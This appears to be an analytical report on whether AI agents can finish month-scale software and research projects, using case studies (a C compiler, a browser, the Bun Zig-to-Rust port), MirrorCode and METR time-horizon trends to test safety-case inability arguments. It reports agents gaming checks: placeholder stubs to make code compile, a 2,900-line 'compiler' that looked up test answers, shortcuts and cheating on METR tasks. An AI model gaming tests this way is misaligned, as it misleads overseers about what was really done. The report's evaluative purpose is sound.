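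Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided the hard parts of the browser and made many small, safe changes without much progress.

The arrangement that worked divided the agents into three roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for specific parts of the browser. Workers completed one task at a time without having to consider the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and if so, the next cycle started afresh. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and settle conflicts between changes, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

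Planners helped because they were responsible for noticing large, unattractive jobs and breaking them up. The compiler project did not need planners at first, since its failing tests served as a list of small jobs. When the kernel left every agent with the same job, Carlini's GCC test gave each one something different to fix, as a planner would have. Agents of equal status can therefore work well together if something outside them supplies separate tasks. The two companies also used different models and locking methods, which makes their projects hard to compare.

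Lin found GPT-5.2 much better at long autonomous work than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 was also a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. Even with the new roles, agents sometimes ran for far too long, and Cursor had to restart them periodically when they drifted from the goal.

It is hard to tell how well the browser works. Lin offers a screenshot and the source code, but no pass rate on browser tests or count of the websites the browser displays correctly. A million lines of code could contain a nearly complete browser or a lot of duplicated and broken code. The experiment is good evidence that hundreds of agents can keep adding to one codebase for a week, but it provides little evidence that they can finish a browser.

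In Cursor's other long project, which had a clearer target, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code from one web interface framework to another. They added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed Cursor's automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

### Moving Bun to another programming language

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, which led to memory leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

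Sumner wanted the new program to have the same structure as the old one. The work went through five stages:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Agents translated all 1,448 files. At this point none of the code worked.
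4. Up to 64 agents at a time fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler had found.
5. Agents repaired failures in Bun's existing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

For each change, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and their instructions were to find reasons it would fail. They caught some errors that the compiler missed, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

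Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began undoing one another's work with Git commands, so he had Claude forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He generally changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work instead of correcting the code himself.

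The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, each day of the port replaced nearly 70 days of one engineer's work, not counting the later repairs.

This is far above the tenfold speed-up that METR thought unlikely in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR assumed that people would check the agents' code in detail, which did not happen here. Sumner read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching errors, but otherwise relied on those agents and the tests. The port therefore shows what speed-up is possible without detailed human checking, but only for one unusually suitable project.

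Liu (2026) criticizes the port because no human has read the entire codebase. He argues that the tests cover known behaviour under known conditions, and don't establish that the program handles errors, heavy loads or simultaneous operations correctly. The test suite, which has more than a million checks, missed 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which supports his argument.

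Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One regression involved a function call inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig runs such a call in every version of the program, but the Rust construct the agents used removes it from the version users receive, so a feature that reloads web pages during development failed for users but still worked in the developers' own test version.

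Still, 19 regressions are few for a change of this size, and the team has fixed them all. By Sumner's count, the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding tool, since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

### Failures that nobody publishes

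These three accounts come from employees of companies that sell AI models or coding tools, and people are much more likely to write about a project that worked. The accounts do mention some failures. Carlini had tried to build the compiler with every earlier model in the Claude 4 series. Most could barely produce a functioning compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that could not compile any large real program. Six days into the Bun port, Sumner said publicly there was a very high chance he would throw all the code away, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*.

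Another port took three complete attempts. Anthropic's guide to moving code between languages describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads one of its product groups, had agents turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He discarded the output of the first two runs, revising the rules each time before starting again. This is sensible when labour is cheap, but a count of published projects would show one success in one attempt rather than one in three.

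Publication bias matters much less to the inability argument than to most questions about AI. One success disproves the claim that no one could build a C compiler with Opus 4.6, however many others tried and gave up. But a developer cannot use the published successes to estimate how often a similar project would work. That requires trying a fixed set of projects and counting the failures.

Testing agents on long coding work is expensive. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) ran agents on only a quarter of the tasks in four benchmarks, because a single run through one of them, LoopsBench, can cost $11,354.

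### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, is the closest thing to a controlled test. An agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It receives the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times and observe the output. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including file utilities, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression tools.

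To solve a task, the agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't succeed by storing the right answers. Epoch AI also scores the program on a separate system where the original is absent, so the program can't pass the work on to it. In a further experiment, the researchers told agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

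MirrorCode is especially relevant to time horizons because nobody divides the project into smaller tasks. A single agent, working in a simple scaffold with automatic summaries, has to design the whole program itself, although it can run the visible tests at any time and fix whatever fails.

The best-known result concerns gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to recreate it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for changing dates, so strictly speaking they did not solve the task.

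Opus 4.6 had also recreated gotree by April, according to an Epoch AI announcement quoted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). It recreated almost every smaller program in the benchmark as well, so its success with gotree was probably not luck.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that as of June, no model had solved any task in the largest size class. Opus 4.7 had the highest score, at 56%. The 19-day run cost $2,600. One of the unsolved programs in April was Pkl, a programming language whose original implementation has 61,000 lines. Opus 4.6 was still making progress on Pkl when it reached its token limit, and Epoch AI thought a larger budget might have been enough.

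Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, cites the MirrorCode paper's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Several stronger models have come out since June, so 56% is probably out of date too. Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the smallest programs and gives agents more tokens, so its scores are not comparable with the June figures.

Memorisation may have affected the results, since the original programs are open source and their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Agents succeeded on some programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did, so it probably doesn't explain most of the results. It may still have helped, and a new program with no public code might be harder to build.

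Another benchmark, ProgramBench, also has agents recreate existing programs, but none of the nine models in its original evaluation fully completed any of its 200 tasks. The tasks include the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite, whose documentation covers only a small part of what the programs do. It isn't clear why the results differ from MirrorCode's, but the difference shows that a success rate on one set of projects may not hold for another.

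### Passing most tests and finishing the product

MirrorCode requires a perfect score, and a benchmark from the software company Replit shows how much stricter that is than requiring a high one. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had nine models build 17 web products through a total of 241 successive feature requests. A separate agent then used each finished product as a customer would, following 544 test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

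These two figures are consistent, because each product has 32 test plans on average, and a build with a 98% chance of passing each one would pass all 32 about 52% of the time if the failures were independent. Across three releases of one family of models, the share of publicly available products that worked completely on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half.

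Results also look better when agents can see the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. For a database, for example, the visible tests check three kinds of query separately, while the hidden tests combine them in one query. Agents based on leading models passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the tests.

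This is a reason to discount the 99% pass rate of Carlini's compiler, since his agents worked against those test suites for two weeks. The compiler's success in building Linux and PostgreSQL is better evidence, because these programs combine C features in many ways that a compiler test does not. But the agents also worked toward building real programs, and the compiler fails on some other programs.

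### The projects beside the horizons

Two of the projects used Claude Opus 4.6 and allow a direct comparison with its 12-hour horizon.

| Project | Model | Agents and running time | Cost | Human time | What the agents could check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 (horizon about 12 hours) | 16 agents, two weeks | Just under $20,000 | No estimate from Carlini | GCC and compiler test suites |
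| Web browser | Several, including GPT-5.2 | Hundreds of agents, about a week | No figure from Lin | Months for a team, in Lin's description of such projects | No tests described |
| Bun port | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 | Up to 64 agents, 11 days | About $165,000 | Three engineers for about a year, according to Sumner | The old code and about 60,000 tests |
| gotree | Claude Opus 4.7; also Opus 4.6 (horizon about 12 hours) | One agent, 14 hours (Opus 4.7) | $251 (Opus 4.7) | 2 to 17 weeks, according to Epoch AI | The original program and visible tests |

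Nobody has timed a person doing any of these projects, so all the human times are estimates. At 40 hours a week, gotree would take a person between 80 and 680 hours, or roughly 7 to 57 times the horizon of Opus 4.6. For an 80-hour task, the constant-hazard curve predicts a 1% chance of success, and the logistic curve with a slope of 1 predicts 13%. For a 680-hour task, the logistic prediction falls to about 2%, and the constant-hazard prediction is practically zero.

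A near-perfect version of gotree would therefore be surprising if gotree were a typical task of its length. More likely, gotree is an easier kind of task because the agent can compare its work with the original at every step. METR's ten failed attempts at projects of more than 20 hours fit this explanation, although they used an older model.

The Bun port looks even more extreme, at about 6,000 hours of human work. But much of that work could be done in parallel, since a large team could have translated the 1,448 files at the same time. The port is therefore poor evidence of how long a serial task Claude Fable 5 can complete, but much stronger evidence that a project's total hours can be a misleading guide to whether agents can deliver it.

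The compiler project was partly serial and partly parallel. Building the kernel was serial while every agent was stuck on the same bug, and became parallel when Carlini brought in GCC. The amount of serial work in a project therefore depends partly on the tools available, and an estimate based on how a human team would work may be too high.

### Which inability arguments survive

The compiler is a counterexample to the claim that a model with a 12-hour horizon cannot be used to build software that would take a person months. The fourth premise was false because the agents never attempted the compiler as one task. The fifth was also false because METR's standard scaffold includes nothing like the compiler project's setup of 16 agents sharing a repository with tests that an expert kept improving.

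Gotree poses a different problem for the inability argument. A single agent attempted the whole project in a plain scaffold, so the fourth premise was true, but the agent still came within one test of a perfect score. To defend the argument, a developer would therefore have to prevent people from dividing the work and also show that the harmful project offers less feedback than gotree did.

The projects do less to weaken an argument about what a model can do without skilled help. Carlini and Sumner are experts who designed the process, noticed when it went wrong and knew how to fix it. Neither project shows whether the agents could have built the tests or recovered from the false starts by themselves. A safety case could still claim that a model cannot run such a project alone, or that a person without programming experience could not run one, but each claim would need separate evidence.

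The goals were also unusually well defined. According to Anthropic's guide, ports suit agents well because the old code serves as a detailed specification, the tests settle disagreements, and each failed test becomes the next task. The compiler and the MirrorCode programs had similar advantages. The browser had the least clear measure of success and the least convincing result. Agents would have even less to check their work against in a research project where nobody knows the answer in advance.

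## Work that splitting and retrying do not rescue

Research projects are the best evidence that agents cannot complete some work, however people divide it. These projects often have no known result to aim for and no easy way to check one. A divided project can also fail because modules that pass their own tests don't work together, or because one step is in a domain where the agent almost never succeeds.

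### Goals that nobody can specify in advance

C has a published standard, so someone planning a C compiler can say what each module should do before any agent starts. In a research project, much of the work is deciding what would count as an answer to the question. A planner could list "choose a hypothesis" and "decide whether the evidence is strong enough" as modules, but couldn't write a test for either. Without those tests, retrying would produce more candidate answers but no way to choose among them.

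Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work of this kind by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables have changed in character.

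Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for running experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired servers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but did none of the engineering for the experiments. Nine of the 11 coauthors who had predicted how this part would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

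The agents also began with hypotheses much like the original authors', but had trouble deciding what to do with them. They tested ideas on small datasets, some hand-picked or artificial, and dropped the ideas when the first results were poor. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

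Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, so a larger one would probably not have helped. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards, even though their drafts fell short of the standard they had been told to meet.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But they objected to basic problems, such as conclusions that did not follow from the experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, they saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may not hold for the best current agents.

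Researchers at OpenAI describe a similar division of labour. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that they still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. But some researchers who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one credited it with important insights. Another thought people were still better at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

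METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives some further support. According to Faisal, models that can finish about a week's worth of checkable work still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement. His article is a brief summary that relies partly on another news report, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is.

An unclear goal does not always stop a project. People often find out what they want by looking at a version of it, and agents can produce versions quickly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's researchers can now test experimental tools in a day instead of several. Fast trials help most when someone can quickly recognise a good result, as with the layout of a web page, and much less with a research direction that may take months to prove wrong.

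### When checking costs too much

Even a reliable check is not much use if it takes nearly as long as the work. Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, and a person can check one attempt in a fraction c of the time they would need to do the task themselves. Finding one success takes 1/p checks on average, so the person spends c/p of that time checking. Retrying saves the person time only if c is smaller than p.

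OpenAI's estimates suggest roughly how short a check must be for retrying to save time. In March, its agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own, so retrying would have saved a researcher no time if each check took more than 13% of the time needed to do the task. By October, that limit had risen to 35%. If each check took a fifth of the time needed to do the task, the researcher would still spend 57% of that time checking. For two-to-four-hour tasks, where the success rate had doubled to 46%, the figure would be 43%.

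This calculation assumes that every attempt is independent and every failed attempt is worthless. In practice, a researcher can often step in partway and save the attempt. OpenAI wrote in its September report that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the September success rates probably exclude some of the work that is hardest to check.

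Open-ended research takes experts particularly long to check. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each review took days and needed an expert on the exact question. If one agent-written paper in ten were good and each review took two days, finding a good one would take 20 days of expert time on average.

AI reviewers are far cheaper than human ones, and the agents in this study had several. One was a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of reconsidering the experiments, partly because the reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents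 gave its reviews too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues see signs here that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, a developer could use a model reviewer to discard bad attempts, or to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything. The latter would have a false acceptance rate of zero but be useless in a retry loop.

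An easy numerical check doesn't guarantee progress either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had six models try to improve a program that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

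METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. The agents' goal was clear and anyone could measure the result, but they had few ideas that worked. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. Two of the contest's most active human contributors had similar trouble, telling METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed.

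The noise is a problem for anyone who relies on retries. If an agent makes a hundred changes that have no effect and keeps the one with the fastest time, it will usually seem to have made progress. Repeating the measurement fixes this. A training run in this contest takes under two minutes on the standard hardware, but repeating the training of a large model would be extremely expensive.

In his January note for METR, Kwa gives a reason to expect agents to do worse on work that no program can check. AI developers can turn any automatically graded task into a training exercise, and they train models extensively on such exercises, so a benchmark made of gradable tasks tends to overestimate how well the models do elsewhere. Infobae reports that METR gave a similar warning about its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, because the index behind that estimate measures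 easily verified tasks.

### Faults between modules

Testing each module separately can miss conflicts between modules. A project with 40 modules has 780 pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a conflict that these tests missed, the project would have a 46% chance of containing none, even if all 40 modules passed their own tests.

Splitting the project more finely creates many more pairs of modules, 12,720 for 160 modules. The risk wouldn't rise in proportion, because smaller modules contain fewer decisions that could conflict and most pairs never interact. A good planner also keeps interfaces narrow so that each module depends on as few others as possible. But retrying single modules can't remove the risk that remains, because each module already passes on its own.

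A test of the whole project can show that a conflict exists without showing where it is. GCC could compile any kernel file in place of the agents' compiler, so Carlini could find the pairs of files that failed together. A new kind of program has no such substitute. Adding its modules one at a time and testing the whole after each addition shows which module triggered the fault, but the mistake may be in an older module that nothing had used in that way before.

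There is little direct evidence on how well agents join modules into a working whole. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* says that tools such as Claude and Codex are not that good at understanding how a piece of code fits into a larger application. The projects in the previous section suggest that agents can overcome this difficulty, at least in software. The compiler and the Bun port both had thousands of parts that had to work together, and agents got them working using tests of the whole program. Joining modules could be a much more serious obstacle when nobody can test the whole until late, as with a large training run that takes weeks.

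### One weak step in a mixed project

A time horizon measured on software is a poor guide to steps of other kinds. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at the screen) are 40 to 100 times shorter. Agents do badly at visual computer use partly because they perceive the screen poorly. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

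By these ratios, an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes in visual computer use. Suppose a 160-hour project consists of 39 four-hour software modules and one four-hour module that requires operating a graphical program by sight. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, the agent has a 3% to 7% chance of completing the visual module. If it gets only one attempt at that module, the whole project's chance of success can't be any higher.

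With a perfect verifier, the agent would need 14 to 34 attempts on average, which may be practical, but a constant hazard would raise that to more than 10,000. Splitting the project made the choice of survival curve almost irrelevant for the software modules, because each was much shorter than the horizon. The choice matters for the visual module, which is much longer than the relevant horizon.

People can often avoid the weak domain. If the graphical program also accepts typed commands, the agent doesn't need to look at the screen. Someone can also split the visual module into steps of a few minutes, provided they can check each one. The ratios come from a 2025 METR study, and models may have become better at reading screens since then. A developer who wants to rely on a weak step has to measure how well the current model performs it and show that the project cannot avoid it.

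Software work is uneven too. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent guide to how long a job takes, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

OpenAI's November figures show how much success rates vary within AI research. The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's report, and the others come from OpenAI's summary.

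| Kind of work | Estimated success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

In broader categories, according to TechRadar, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. The low rates for programming are surprising, since agents have had the most training there. Part of the difference could be due to length, because monitoring a run may be a shorter and more repetitive job than changing the code that serves a model to millions of people.

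If a project needed one task of each of the five kinds in the table, agents with a single attempt at each would complete it about 1.4% of the time, assuming independent failures. If a person did the two hardest tasks, the chance would rise to 20%. If failures were random and someone could recognise every success, agents could complete all five tasks by retrying, in an average of 13 attempts in total. But a 25% success rate could mean that agents always complete a quarter of serving tasks and never the rest, in which case retrying would not help.

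In its September report, OpenAI expects the unevenness to matter more as automation proceeds, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. OpenAI also notes that a failure in any part of the research process can hold up the whole process.

### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

Naam's claim that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in real work rests mainly on the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates this horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from what the company's data directly imply, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and errors in the agents' tools.

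Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from METR's chart and the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index. The prediction for Google is roughly six hours, 41 times longer than its figure, and the prediction for OpenAI is roughly nine hours, 33 times longer. Naam attributes the gap partly to the fact that benchmarks need tasks a program can grade. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

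Some of the gap may come from METR's use of newcomers' times. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google count their own experts' hours, a tenfold correction reduces the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from index scores, not measured by testing these models on METR's tasks. Even the smaller gaps are a good reason not to expect benchmark performance from an agent working alone inside a company.

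The slow growth is harder to dismiss, but OpenAI's figures suggest that it is specific to high success rates. Fitting a logistic curve to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and between two and three hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon on these curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are very rough, because each curve is fitted to two rounded figures and extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those the figures describe. Still, Naam could be right about the 80% horizon even if agents' ability to complete longer tasks was growing quickly.

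Weak domains could produce this pattern. Suppose a quarter of the tasks researchers delegate are of kinds the agent always fails. Its overall success rate can then never exceed 75%, so it has no 80% horizon, even if it completes month-long tasks of every other kind. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against handing agents a random sample of a company's work without supervision, but much weaker evidence that an agent cannot complete a project made up of the work it does well.

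The rise in OpenAI's figures is uncertain as well. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rates overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned to delegate work that agents do well, and understate it if they began delegating more ambitious work.

### People doing the weak steps

Most of this evidence concerns agents working without help. In the mixed project, a person could do the one visual module in four hours, 2.5% of the total work, and leave the remaining 156 hours to agents. The horizon for visual computer use would then no longer limit the project.

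Research would require more human work, because it involves choosing hypotheses and judging evidence throughout a project. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments by themselves, so a researcher who chose better experiments could have saved a great deal of labour. OpenAI's researchers evidently value such help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll was small, and its respondents work for the company that makes the model.

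Experienced researchers know which ideas are worth testing and can often see when a result is wrong. Some of them complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it on a larger scale. A person without that expertise might accept the slop, or choose experiments no better than the agents' own. The argument that agents can't complete a project because their research judgement is poor is therefore much stronger when the user also lacks that judgement than when the user is an experienced research team. If experts have to do a quarter of a project themselves, agents can make them at most four times faster, but the team can still finish the project.

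## Horizon growth and how soon a limit expires

Faisal relays a time horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra, roughly 15 times what METR estimated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a year earlier. METR changed its task suite in between, so the comparison is loose. But growth this fast weakens the inability argument, because the measured horizon may no longer describe the best available model and a much better model may arrive before the next review.

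### Doubling times

Faisal reports that the best horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). It used to grow more slowly. In January 2026, METR calculated a long-run doubling time of 196 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
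|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Over two years, the long-run rate would multiply a horizon by 13 and the latest rate would multiply it by about 100.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* had already put growth at tenfold a year after METR enlarged its suite in January. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model on its own attempts at tasks) used a large share of the computing budget. The reasoning is presumably that developers can increase this kind of training faster than their total budget only while it is a small part of that budget. The November figure shows no such slowdown, although a trend line through several years of models would take time to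 show one.

In April 2026, Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact because the newest estimates were noisy. METR's investigation at Anthropic has since provided separate evidence that it is real. Infobae reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

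How long the acceleration will probably last depends on its cause. If it comes from higher spending, it should fade when spending stops rising so quickly. If it comes from AI helping with research, better models could speed it up further. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

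A developer therefore has little reason to assume that growth will soon return to the long-run rate. Calculating with both rates at least shows how much the estimate depends on which one is used.

### METR's projection and what followed

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated its worst case for OpenAI's horizons in April 2026 in three steps:

1. It redrew its data at random many times. From each redrawn set, it estimated both the model's horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's horizons had grown over the past few years.
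2. For each set, it extended the horizon forward at that rate. It started 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a value that only one projection in 40 exceeded.

Starting 60 days early raises every later value by about 40% if the doubling time is four months. Even with this allowance, doubling 2 hours 42 minutes every four months would have given about nine hours by mid-April. METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes was higher because the 97.5th percentile reflects redrawn sets with a long initial horizon, fast growth or both. METR set its ceiling at 20 hours because it believed most other extrapolations from the same data would also stay below that.

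Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In March, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours". That exceeds the worst case for April and may also exceed the 20-hour ceiling.

These results don't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models. In Lee's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has a horizon of about six hours, well within the projected range. The later figures are also not strictly comparable with the forecast, because METR enlarged its task suite in January and corrected a fitting mistake in March. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

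But the outcome does show a problem with relying on one developer's trend. METR's 20-hour ceiling could have held for every OpenAI model and still been a poor guide to what a person could build in April 2026, because that person could have used Anthropic's model. METR used the projection to support a claim about the risks from OpenAI's own agents, and it suits that purpose. Anyone who claims that nobody can build a certain program has to allow for the fastest-improving developer whose model people can obtain.

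Some other forecasts have been too high and others too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was only about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes forecasting too low. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She had set the median above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is close to her 80th percentile.

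METR noted in the 2025 report that it had been making projections for only about eight months. The 97.5th percentile of past growth also doesn't account for a breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power.

### Upper limits from a saturated suite

An inability argument needs an upper limit on the agent's horizon, and a benchmark can provide one only if it contains tasks that the agent fails. If the agent passes almost every task, the benchmark is saturated. Its results then show that the agent's horizon is at least a certain length, but a horizon several times longer would produce nearly the same results.

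METR's suite was close to this point when it tested Opus 4.6, and a few tasks had a large effect on the estimate. METR reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt on three of these tasks, while Opus 4.5 had passed none of its attempts on one, a quarter on another and half on the third.

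Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation problems. So the result gives no reason to prefer the lower figure, but it shows that a handful of long tasks can make the difference between a seven-hour horizon and a twelve-hour one.

Cheating makes the upper limit even harder to determine. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same kind of scoring choice had changed the estimate by only about an hour.

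Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what an agent has shown it can do, but it can set the upper limit too low, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success can set the limit too high, because it credits the agent with work it never did. METR would have to close the loophole and run the task again to find out which scoring is more accurate. Until someone does that, nobody can safely base an inability argument on the 11.3-hour figure.

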